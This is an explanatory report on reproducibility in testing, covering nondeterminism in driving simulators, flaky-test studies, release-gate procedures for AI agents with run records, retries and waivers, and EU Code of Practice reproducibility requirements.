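**Timing between programs.** The driving system is usually several programs that exchange messages. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source system, separate modules detect obstacles, predict their movements and plan the car's path. Huai, Chen and colleagues found in *DeFT* (2026) that the planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but that the messages it has received at a given moment vary between runs. If a planner runs ten times a second and a message about a pedestrian arrives just too late for one cycle, the car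 brakes a tenth of a second later. At 15 metres per second, it travels another 1.5 metres in that time.

*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that 30 repeats of one simulation differed even without simulated sensor noise. The researchers attributed the differences to message timing and a component of the driving software that did not always find the same solution.

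A simulator can avoid timing differences by waiting for the driving software before each step, which CARLA calls synchronous mode. However, a test that waits cannot show whether the software is too slow for a real road, so the developer has to test its speed separately.

### Six scenarios, each run a thousand times

Chance and colleagues measured how much CARLA's results vary. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes through a T-junction, with no automated driving system involved, and repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times. They used synchronous mode and a fixed time step, and ran other software alongside the simulator to load the processors by up to 95%.

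They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs, at the moment when it was largest, and accepted values of up to 1 cm. A tolerance of 1 metre would have been too large to distinguish a collision from a near miss, and an extremely small one would have flagged trivial differences.

| Scenario | Largest deviation | With load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
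| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Large deviations can be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who ran the scenario only 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no such run (0.997¹⁰⁰). A tester who checks only the standard deviation can also miss a rare error. If 999 runs agree and one is 30 cm off, the standard deviation is just under 1 cm, which meets the tolerance. Testers should therefore check the worst single run as well.

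Collisions caused the largest deviations. About five seconds after a car hit a pedestrian, even a second car not involved in the collision began to deviate. Chance and colleagues recommend ending a simulation at the first collision and keeping the processor load at or below 75%.

Collisions can still make repeated runs of a scenario diverge in CARLA. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports five runs of one scenario with the same random seed. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then split into two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

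Ending the simulation at the first collision works if any collision means failure, but it rules out tests of what the car does next. Huai and colleagues mention a 2023 accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was then trapped under a Cruise driverless car. A simulation that ended at the first impact would have stopped before the driverless car became involved.

The pedestrians in Chance and colleagues' tests repeated almost perfectly because they walked fixed routes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) states that pedestrian movement in CARLA can be completely random even with the same seed. A tester who needs a repeatable pedestrian should therefore specify the route.

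### How often the verdict changes

A deviation of a few centimetres often doesn't change whether a test passes. To find out how often it does, Amini and colleagues generated random scenarios for five combinations of simulator, driving system and test design, and ran each scenario ten times. They counted a test as flaky if it passed in some runs and failed in others. The table shows the result for the pass condition with the most flaky tests in each combination.

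| Simulator and driving system | Flaky tests |
|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser | 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 74% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, lane-keeping on an empty road | 1% |

A single run can miss many failures. With Pylot, 19 of 1,000 random scenarios failed the test of distance from other vehicles when each ran once, and 66 failed at least once when each ran ten times.

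Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the street disappeared from under the car. In the others, the car behaved erratically or the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as whether the car set off when the light turned green. Amini and colleagues recommend investigating these cases rather than discarding them as simulator errors, because they may reveal real faults in the driving system.

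Rerunning every test takes a lot of computing time, so the researchers also trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests were flaky, meaning that their results would vary between runs. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that were correct with the share of flaky tests found, ranged from 82% to 96%. A developer could use such a classifier to choose which tests to rerun, but a must-pass scenario needs repeated runs regardless of the prediction.

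Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found a similar problem with a standard set of scenarios in the more recent *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and 96 (44%) were flaky. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 were. The driving systems and scenarios also differed between the two simulators, so the difference in flakiness can't be attributed to the simulators alone.

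The 44% figure depends on a strict definition. Osikowicz and colleagues treat two runs as the same only if the car breaks each safety rule the same number of times. If the car hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the next, it fails both times, but the scenario still counts as flaky. By contrast, if the car passes a cyclist at 60 cm in one run and 80 cm in another without breaking a rule, the runs count as the same, even though the distances differ by far more than 1 cm.

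Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the sensor data and driving commands step by step. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor data, so most of the variation began when the simulator set up the scene. They report that the similarity between runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Small differences can produce such a low figure, because their measure multiplies the similarities of all the steps, and 12 seconds contain 480 values. If each pair of values were 99.5% similar, the product would be 9%.

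In one of the most variable scenarios, another car was supposed to cut in front of the candidate. In one run it accelerated, cut in and caused a severe collision. In another it changed lanes while still behind the candidate and the collision was milder, so the candidate faced a different test each time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each to check a simulator before relying on it. At five minutes per run, this takes about 25 hours.

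### Replaying the input to one module

Huai and colleagues reran each of 658 simulated collisions involving Apollo nine times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 happened in all nine. For the other 187, a rerun without a collision after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked.

Their tool, DeFT, avoids this problem by testing only the planning module. It records the messages between Apollo's modules, works out which ones the planner had received at each moment, and gives the planner the same messages again. To check a reconstruction, it measures the distance between the original planned path and the new one. When the two paths had to match exactly, DeFT reproduced 97% of about 231,000 plans, while rerunning whole scenarios reproduced about 0.5%. It also reproduced the faulty plan behind all 658 collisions.

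A repaired planner that no longer produces the faulty plan could still produce one that causes a different collision. The engineer cannot check for this with the recorded messages, because they describe what happened after the car followed the old plan. The engineer still has to run the repaired system in a full simulation.

### Recorded traffic that does not react

Developers can also build scenarios from recordings of real traffic. The simulator moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths while the candidate drives the car that made the recording. The traffic is realistic as long as the candidate drives much like the original car. If it drives differently, the other vehicles do not react. Recorded tools have a similar limitation when an agent makes a request that is not in the recording.

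Suppose the original car drove at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. A more cautious candidate drives at 13 metres per second. The car behind, still travelling at 15, closes the gap by 2 metres each second and hits the candidate after ten seconds. The candidate fails because the car behind doesn't slow down, which a real driver almost certainly would have done.

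Replaying a recording can also make the test too easy. Suppose a pedestrian stepped into the road after six seconds, 90 metres from where the car started, and the original car, driving at 15 metres per second, had to brake. A candidate driving at 18 metres per second reaches that point after five seconds, before the pedestrian steps out, so it passes the test because it drove faster. To prevent this, the tester can have the pedestrian step out when the car is 30 metres away instead of at a fixed time.

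A tester can check whether a recording still applies by comparing the candidate's path with the original car's path up to the critical moment. If the paths differ too much, the run should count as no result. Running the old driving system on its own recording is also a useful control.

Simulated drivers avoid impossible collisions because they can brake or change lanes in response to the candidate, but they also introduce variation. Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish deliberate randomness, such as a driver model that sometimes brakes late, from accidental differences caused by the simulator. Fixing the seed should make the deliberate randomness repeatable, but it does not control the accidental differences. Even in a perfectly repeatable simulator, two candidates that drive differently will meet different traffic, so a fair comparison needs many seeds.

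A simulated driver can also hide a candidate's mistake. If the candidate pulls out dangerously and the simulated driver always brakes in time, the test records no collision, so the grader should also check how hard that driver braked. Recorded traffic is better for reproducing an incident until the candidate departs from the original path, after which simulated drivers are better for testing what happens.

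### What approval rules say about simulation

The rules adopted in June include UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of cars, buses and lorries with automated driving systems. The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A companion proposal for a worldwide technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The manufacturer must also document its case that the system is safe and monitor the vehicles after release.

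GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment to the worldwide regulation, proposed shortly before the vote, would have required manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limitations. For CARLA, such a document might state that results are repeatable to 1 cm only before a collision and with the processor load at or below 75%. The amendment also clarified which provisions apply to confirmatory tests on a track.

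The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow simulation as evidence if the manufacturer demonstrates that its simulation tools are credible, including by comparing their results with physical tests.

Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests required by other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the participants have not yet agreed on credibility levels, safety margins or how to treat uncertainty.

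Testers can check a simulator by staging the same scenario on a track with a dummy pedestrian and comparing how far from the pedestrian each car stops. Suppose the simulated car stops 100 cm short and the real car stops 70 cm short. If repeated runs vary by only 1 cm in the simulator and 5 cm on the track, the simulator overestimates the safety margin in this scenario. If the simulated runs vary by 50 cm, testers can learn little from a single comparison, so they need to compare averages over many runs.

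A simulator can give repeatable results and still overestimate how well the car brakes. Running the scenario in another simulator may expose such an error. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes giving more weight to verdicts on which two simulators agree, although both could share the same error. Track tests check the simulator more directly, but only for scenarios similar to those staged on the track. If these tests show that a simulator overstates distances by up to 30 cm, and its results vary by another 10 cm between runs, a simulated gap of less than 40 cm should not count as a pass.

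## Release rules that record and block tests that cannot be rerun

A release gate can apply similar caution to every kind of test by not counting a pass that nobody can rerun. It needs a record of each run, a way to classify reruns, and limits on retries and exceptions. Verma describes the record, *AgentAssay* supplies verdicts and statistics, and large software companies have years of experience with retries. The central rule is that a developer must rebuild a scenario from its record before a pass counts. This rule is an inference from how often models, tools and environments change, not a published standard.

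### What to record about each run

Verma's run record is a structured file that describes the model, software, hardware, settings and scoring behind a result. Two of Verma's experiments with Qwen3-8B on school maths questions show how much one unrecorded setting can change a score. In the first, the model scored 0.08% when the software stopped every answer after eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024 tokens. In the second, Verma generated one set of answers and marked it with three programs that looked for the final answer in different ways. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

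For an agent, the record needs at least ten fields.

| Field | What to record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate version | Exact model revision, or the supplier's version name, date and fingerprint | Whether the company tested the model it is releasing |
| Prompts | Full text of the instructions and templates | Whether anyone reworded them after the test |
| Agent code | Exact revision of the program that runs the loop | Whether it handles tool calls and errors as it did in the test |
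| Inference engine | Version, kernels, number format, caching, temperature, length limit | Whether different software could explain a different answer |
| Tools | Version of each tool and every reply it gave | Whether the agent saw the same exchange rate |
| Environment image | Digest of the container and its starting data | Whether the packages and order database match |
| Resource limits | Memory, processors, time limits, network access | Whether a tight limit could have caused a crash |
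| Grader | Version, rule and tolerance, plus the model and prompt if a model grades | Whether grading the trace again gives the same verdict |
| Seeds | Seeds for the agent, simulated user and environment | Whether the runs are separate draws or one lucky draw repeated |
| Attempts | Every run started, including crashes and retries | Whether the developer picked the best run |

Verma mostly tests models that answer a question in a single response, so the rows on tool replies, container resources and attempts are additions for agents. Anthropic's experiment on memory limits supports the container resources row, since removing the limit raised an agent's success rate by 6 percentage points.

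A version name such as "main" or "latest" is useless in this record because it can refer to different files on different days. Verma recommends an automatic check that fails the run if a required field is missing, a version name can be reassigned, a digest doesn't lead to a stored file, or the scorer has no version. The developer should create the record before starting the model, because a record reconstructed afterwards can omit a setting that changed the score.

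To try to regenerate a particular failure exactly, the shop also needs what Verma calls a "replay bundle", which adds the request order, the batches, the cache state and a copy of the environment.

The number of attempts is the hardest field to verify because a developer can leave out bad runs. A sensible safeguard, which Verma does not propose, is to have the program that starts the runs number them in sequence and save each number before the run begins, so that a deleted run leaves a gap.

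*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises companies to keep records of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations at least until they have finished rolling it out. For a release gate, the shop should keep these records for as long as the release is in use, because a customer may report an overpayment months after the rollout.

### The gate as a procedure

For each required scenario, the gate works through five steps:

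1. Check the run record, and stop if a field is missing or a version name can change.
2. Rebuild the scenario from the record alone, on a clean machine, and run it again.
3. Classify the rerun as exactly replayable, reproducible within tolerance, not rerunnable or an infrastructure error.
4. If the scenario reruns properly, carry out the planned number of runs with new seeds and grade them all.
5. Return pass, fail or inconclusive.

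The clean machine matters because the original may hold a file or cached reply that the record omits. A rerun on the original machine would then succeed, and the omission would go unnoticed.

The three verdicts come from *AgentAssay*, which calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. A scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs has an interval of about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200 runs, the pass rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%, and the agent passes. A set of scenarios fails if any scenario in it fails, and it cannot pass if any is inconclusive.

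The record should give the reason for every inconclusive verdict. More runs can settle a result that is inconclusive because the sample is small, but not one that is inconclusive because nobody can restore the test's conditions.

*AgentAssay* sends inconclusive results to a person for review instead of blocking the release, because teams may be willing to accept them with human oversight. For a required scenario, blocking is the better default, because an unrepeatable pass is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%, and an agent should not be released just because nobody reviewed the result. Bousetouane similarly blocks any candidate that lacks mandatory compliance evidence, whatever its average score. Under *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating agents by the quality of the evidence about them, an agent cannot pass a gate on documentation alone. A manager can still release the agent,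 but only by signing a waiver.

### The refund agent at the gate

Suppose the shop sets two conditions for its refund scenario. The agent must never refund more than the customer paid, and other failures, such as refunding nothing, must occur in fewer than 5% of runs. The table applies the procedure to seven situations. Both "fail" and "inconclusive" block the release.

| Situation | Class | Verdict |
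|---|---|---|
| The shop runs the model itself, and a rerun with the old seed repeats a correct refund byte for byte | Exactly replayable | Inconclusive until enough runs with new seeds pass |
| The rate comes from the record at $1.12, and the agent refunds $110 in 123 of 124 runs and nothing in the other | Reproducible within tolerance | Pass |
| Under the same conditions, the ledger shows a refund of $112 in one run | Reruns, but outside tolerance | Fail |
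| The agent passed last month at a rate that nobody recorded | Not rerunnable | Inconclusive |
| A new agent searches by email address, and the recording has no reply to that search | Not rerunnable | Inconclusive |
| The agent refunded $112 last month at an unrecorded rate, and the ledger entry survives | Not rerunnable | Fail |
| The order database fails to start on the first attempt and on two logged retries | Infrastructure error | Inconclusive |

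The surviving ledger entry blocks the release because it proves that this version can overpay. An engineer can also infer from the entry and the coat's €100 price that the exchange rate was about $1.12 per euro, then repair the test by building a replayable scenario with that rate.

Classifying a failure as an infrastructure error requires evidence from outside the candidate, such as a health check showing that the database was down before the agent started. Without this rule, a developer could blame any awkward failure on infrastructure. If a container runs out of memory because the agent installed a huge package, the agent contributed to the crash, so the run should count as a failure if the memory limit matches the one in production.

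### How many runs a 5% limit takes

The shop could require 59 runs without a failure, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate just under 5%. But a good candidate that fails only 1% of the time would still have about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁹) and being blocked.

A longer test can allow a few failures and still keep out bad candidates. If an agent fails each run independently with probability p, its chance of having no more than c failures in n runs is

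P(pass) = Σᵢ₌₀ᶜ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

For each number of allowed failures, the shop chooses the smallest n at which a candidate with a 5% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 2% | Passes if true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% | 5% |

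These plans come from the formula, not from a published gate. With 124 runs, the agent passes if it has at most two failures and fails if it has 11 or more. An agent at the 5% limit would have 11 or more failures only about one time in 20. Three to ten failures is an inconclusive result. The shop can then repair the agent or plan a larger test, but it can't keep adding runs until the figures look better.

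The choice of plan matters even more when there are many required scenarios. Suppose a candidate must pass 40 scenarios and fails 0.1% of its runs in each. If each scenario requires 59 runs without a failure, the candidate has a 9% chance of passing all 40. If each allows up to two failures in 124 runs, the chance is 99%. A candidate that fails 1% of its runs in each scenario would almost never pass all 40 under either plan, so an organization that considers that failure rate acceptable needs longer tests or fewer required scenarios.

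### Stopping a test early

Sequential testing saves runs by checking the results after each run and stopping when the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* uses a method by the statistician Abraham Wald that compares how well two possible rates explain the results so far.

For the refund agent, the two rates could be 1% and 5%. A failure is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%. A correct run is slightly less likely at 5% (0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96), so about 39 correct runs cancel out one failure. The shop can turn this into a simple score:

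- The score starts at 73.
- Each correct run subtracts 1, and each failure adds 39.
- The agent passes if the score reaches 0, and the gate blocks it if the score reaches 121.

With this rule, an agent that fails 5% of runs passes the test slightly less than 5% of the time, and one that fails 1% of runs passes about 93% of the time. The agent with the 1% failure rate needs about 105 runs on average, compared with up to 124 in the fixed test. An agent that fails only 0.1% of runs needs about 76.

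The sequential test saves few runs on bad candidates, because the fixed test can also stop early. An agent can't pass the fixed test once it has failed three times, which takes about 59 runs on average for an agent with a 5% failure rate. The sequential test takes about 57 for the same agent.

*AgentAssay* gives an example with larger savings, in which the test has to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one. A fixed test takes 109 runs, while a sequential test takes an average of 52 if the agent's pass rate is 90%. The paper reports 34 runs for an agent at 80%, but its formula gives about 54, so the sequential test saves roughly half the runs in both cases. In the paper's experiments, the method cut the number of runs by 78%.

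*AgentAssay* recommends at most 30 runs per scenario for routine checks of new code and describes this as enough to detect a 15-point drop. That is too few to enforce a 5% limit on the failure rate, because even if all 30 runs pass, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

### What software companies learned about retries

Google had a large flaky-test problem long before developers tested agents. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of changes from passing to failing. An average project had about 1,000 tests and needed all of them to pass before release, so about 15 would probably fail because of flakiness.

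Google let developers mark a test as flaky, and then reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. Micco acknowledges that this encouraged developers to ignore the flakiness. It also delayed the discovery of real faults, because three runs of a 15-minute test took 45 minutes. Some developers dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it.

Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, measured how many real faults such dismissals could hide. They studied 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times, and if the test passes once, it does not block the build. Tests that had been flaky at some other time revealed more than a third of the faults.

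Haben and colleagues also tried software that predicts which tests are flaky. Of the tests it flagged, 99.2% were flaky, but a team that ignored failures in those tests would have missed 76.2% of the faults. This was possible because flaky failures vastly outnumbered real ones. They counted a fault only if the test failed on every rerun, so their figures leave out faults that appear only some of the time. Agents often have faults of this kind. An agent that overpays on half its refunds would pass Chromium's rule 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶).

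A gate for agents should therefore retry only after an infrastructure error, cap the number of retries in advance, and log every attempt. If the agent fails a completed run, a later pass counts as an additional result and does not replace the failure. This rule is stricter than Google's or Chromium's because an agent's randomness also affects its customers.

Logging retries is practical even at very large scale. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* describes a system that processes more than 350 million test executions a day and stores the retries, error messages and environment for each run. Flaky tests had caused up to 21% of failures in the main version of one of the company's products, and reruns in another part of that product wasted over 150,000 hours of developers' time a year.

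### Quarantine with an expiry date

A team can also quarantine a flaky test so that it no longer blocks releases while someone investigates it. Google does this automatically when a test becomes too flaky, although Micco warns that quarantining can hide a real bug. A later Google article adds that if the randomness comes from the product's own code, ignoring the test means ignoring a bug that customers will encounter.

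Quarantined tests accumulate unless someone is responsible for them. *Phase 1*, a plan by the software company GitLab to reduce flakiness, reports that over 400 tests had shared owners and that tests without a clear owner never get fixed. The current rules in GitLab's *Test Quarantine Process* are much stricter, limiting a quick quarantine to three days and a long one to three months. Each test has an owner who must post weekly updates and justify any extension. To return a test to normal use, the team has to fix the cause and see more than 100 clean runs, or replace the test with better coverage. GitLab's *Flaky tests* adds that the worst cases become production incidents if they stay open for more than 24 hours.

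At Atlassian, quarantined tests continue to run in the background, and the system restores them after they have run long enough without trouble. The shop should do the same, because the extra runs may reveal why a test fails. If the refund scenario fails only when the euro is expensive, comparing a month of results with the exchange rate would probably show the pattern.

GitLab deletes a test after three months in quarantine, with the owning team's approval. That is reasonable for one of many thousands of software tests, but deleting the refund scenario would remove the shop's only check against overpayment. A required scenario should count as inconclusive while it is in quarantine, so that each release needs a waiver. When the quarantine expires, the shop should stop granting waivers until someone repairs or replaces the scenario.

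A fault that appears in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. GitLab reduces this risk by also asking for the cause and monitoring the test for a week after it returns.

### Waivers that name a person

Releasing an agent with an inconclusive test result is sometimes safer than delaying it. For example, the order database needed for the test may be down when the new version of the refund agent would close a security hole that criminals are already exploiting.

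*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that approves agents with a pass rate of at least 95% in simulation and blocks those below 80%. In between, an authorised person must review the agent before it goes into production. The shop can use the same arrangement for waivers, but a bare approval would tell a later investigator very little. Each waiver should state:

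- who approved it, preferably someone whose own deadline does not depend on the release
- which candidate and scenario it covers
- why the shop could not wait
- what safeguard replaces the missing test, such as human approval of every refund
- when it expires

The verdict should remain "inconclusive" in the record, with the waiver beside it, so that nobody later mistakes it for a pass.

A waiver should not cover a documented failure. In Bousetouane's scheme, a critical safety failure blocks an agent until someone resolves it. If the shop decides to accept a $2 overpayment, it should openly change the criterion for every future candidate instead of excusing this one.

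### Changes that cancel an old pass

A pass applies only to the version and conditions that the developer tested. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, reports a case from a real project in which a reviewer's changes produced a new version of the code after the old one had passed its tests. Under the project's rules, this cancelled both the test evidence and the approval. This single case shows that the rule is workable, but not how reliably the system applies it.

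How much an agent is retested should depend on what has changed. The following rules apply the same principle to the other parts of a scenario.

| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt, agent code or inference engine | Rerun every required scenario |
| Format of a tool's replies | Update the recordings and rerun the scenarios that use the tool |
| Memory, time limits or network access | Rerun the scenarios in which the agent uses them |
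| Grader | Grade the stored traces again, and rerun if they lack something the new grader needs |
| Refund policy | Correct the expected results and rerun the affected scenarios |

A supplier can change a hosted model without telling its customers, so passes also need an expiry date. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes requiring an agent to present signed statements, including one that the tests passed, before it can put software into production. Each statement is valid for one request and for a limited time, and a program rejects it otherwise, so nobody can reuse an old result. A pass on a model that the shop runs itself could last until something changes, while a pass on a hosted model might last a week.

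### Maiorano's gate over 38 runs

Maiorano's marketing assistant is one of the few systems with a published history of an automated release gate in use. The gate ran 38 times in four weeks, covering more than 20 internal releases, and scored each version on five measures.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a problem | At least 80% |
| Conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context | At least 90% |
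| Response time, excluding the slowest 5% of answers | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers that cited a source when they needed one | At least 80% |

The gate returns PROMOTE if a version meets every threshold. It returns ROLLBACK if any score falls below 70% of its threshold, which is 56% for citations. Otherwise it returns HOLD, and an engineer investigates.

The gate issued 36 PROMOTEs, two ROLLBACKs and no HOLDs. Both ROLLBACKs came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Without the citation measure, the gate would have promoted both versions. The gate caught two serious regressions, but it never issued a HOLD, so there is no evidence of how well HOLD works.

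Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on 60 individual answers with those of a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The verdicts matched on 63% of the answers, with a kappa of only 0.13. Maiorano attributes much of the disagreement to slow responses, which the gate rejects but whose slowness doesn't show in the text Gemini judged. That doesn't explain why Gemini rejected nine of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features and missing text. Two human evaluators agreed with the gate about as poorly, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.

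The gate would not detect a scenario that nobody could rerun. Its published logic runs each scenario once, calculates the five scores and compares them with the thresholds, so a pass that nobody can repeat counts like any other. An outage that makes a scenario fail is equally hard to detect, because 26 of the 133 scenarios in the largest test could fail without bringing task completion below 80%.

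In the published results, runs with the same number of scenarios also had identical safety scores. All nine runs with 59 scenarios scored 97%, and all eight with 106 scored 96%. The same few safety scenarios probably failed every time, but the average was still high enough to pass. Requiring those scenarios to pass would have exposed the pattern and forced someone to repair the assistant before each release.

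The question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios during the study, and the task completion rate fell slightly. Maiorano thinks the new questions were harder, but cannot rule out that the assistant got worse. Running an old version of the assistant on the new questions would have distinguished between the two explanations, if the developers had kept enough records to rebuild it.

### Cost, delays and the loss of realistic tests

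Repeated runs can be expensive. *AgentAssay* estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost between $25,000 and $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. Its own experiments, however, cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. A gate with 40 required scenarios, each run 124 times, needs 4,960 runs, which would cost about $150 at three cents per run and about $50,000 at $10. In Maiorano's study, each extra test took about six seconds, so 4,960 tests would take about eight hours if run one after another.

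A developer can keep costs down by running each scenario once after every code change and saving the full test for versions that might be released. *AgentAssay* suggests another way to save money, which is to compare "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it calls, how many steps it takes and how often it recovers from errors. In its experiments, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of regressions, while comparing passes and failures detected none. A changed fingerprint does not show whether the change is harmful, so fingerprints are better for deciding when to run the full test than for replacing it. If a full test costs more than the failures it could prevent, the scenario should not be on the required list.

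**Blocked releases.** If each of 40 required scenarios has a 1% chance of an infrastructure error, at least one error will occur in 33% of release tests. One retry per scenario reduces this to 0.4% if the errors are independent, but a long outage would make the retry fail too. Google's 15 or so spurious failures per release came from requiring all 1,000 tests to pass, which is a good reason to keep the required list short. The shop should also count its waivers, because if most releases need one for the same scenario, that scenario is in effect no longer required.

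The most serious objection is that strict rules encourage developers to drop realistic tests. In one week, 0.5% of Google's small tests were flaky, compared with 1.6% of medium and 14% of large ones, according to figures from Google's Jeff Listfield quoted by Trunk, which sells tools for managing flaky tests. Large tests are usually more realistic because they involve more of the system. A team under pressure to release could replace a test of the whole refund process with a small test that always passes and reveals much less.

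The shop can weaken this incentive by keeping realistic tests that nobody can rerun and using them only to hold a release, never to approve one. Removing a required scenario should need the same named approval as a waiver. The gate in *AgentAssay* provides a partial check by sending a candidate to a person if the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour. One of its coverage measures is the share of the agent's tools that the tests use, so dropping the only scenario that issues a refund would lower that measure. But a trivial call to the refund tool would restore it, so someone still has to check that the list of scenarios covers what customers do.

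## What regulators, standards bodies and developers require

Outside vehicle approval, which has its own rules for simulation, official requirements are weaker than the release gate described above. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most capable AI models includes provisions on reproducibility. American and international guidance, also voluntary, recommends many of the same practices. None of these documents includes an instruction to block a release because a test cannot be rerun.

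### Reproducibility in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most advanced models on the market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet the extra obligations by signing the European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and following its *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply with the Act in another way. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, and warned that the training threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

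The chapter applies to models, not to the systems other companies build with them, so the shop would have no duties under it even if its refund agent ran on one of these models.

Before a covered model goes on the market, its developer must carry out a full risk assessment. Appendix 3.1 requires the tests in that assessment to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the conditions of the test), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour under other conditions) and reproducibility. The glossary defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" from the same data, methods, code and conditions, so that others can check or improve on the work. This definition is close to the National Academies' and does not specify how far two results may differ and still count as consistent.

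The glossary gives examples of how a developer can demonstrate reproducibility:

- Independent experts review the work or reproduce the results.
- The developer securely gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, enough of the test data, code, documentation and computing environment.
- The developer uses public interfaces, technical standards and tools.

A successful reproduction is by far the strongest evidence of the three. Public tools make a test easier to repeat, but they don't show that the result would be the same. A developer who ran a test once with a standard tool on a live website would have used one of the listed methods, even if nobody could later restore the website as it was during the test.

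The glossary lists repeated runs under internal validity, along with large samples and close inspection of traces. It suggests changing the conditions between runs, for example by varying the prompts or the safeguards. Metrologists would call agreement across such changes "reproducibility".

The reproducibility duty is hard to apply to some tests. The chapter also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and it lists red-teaming among its example methods. Nobody can rerun a red-teaming exercise under the same conditions. The developer can keep the full record and let outsiders grade it again, but it is unclear from the glossary whether that is enough to meet the duty.

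### Ten years of documents, but not of models

Under Measure 10.1, developers must keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. The description alone is not enough to replay the tests, and a developer could keep it while deleting the container images, the traces and the model itself.

The chapter also requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. This access is part of market monitoring, which ends when the developer withdraws the model. If that happens after two years, a reviewer in the third year could still ask for the test results but might have no model to test.

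The security rules give developers a reason to delete old models, because a developer must protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, until it publishes or securely deletes them. The duty also ends once a more capable model's weights are publicly available, which lightens the burden for older models.

A different rule gives traces some protection by requiring the developer to send the AI Office a report before release with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder to show only the best runs, but five samples are too few to reliably find an uncommon fault. If a grader wrongly passed 5% of runs, five samples would include at least one of those runs only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

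### Why the Code does not block unrepeatable passes

Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if it judges the model's risks acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model and adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks. The judgement must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that the tests underestimated what the model can do.

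Suppose a model scores 0.50 on a test of dangerous skills, and a score of 0.60 would put it in a higher risk category. The score is five standard deviations below that threshold if the standard deviation across repeated runs is 0.02, but only 1.25 if it is 0.08. A developer that ran the test once and can't run it again doesn't know which case applies, so it should assume a wide margin of error.

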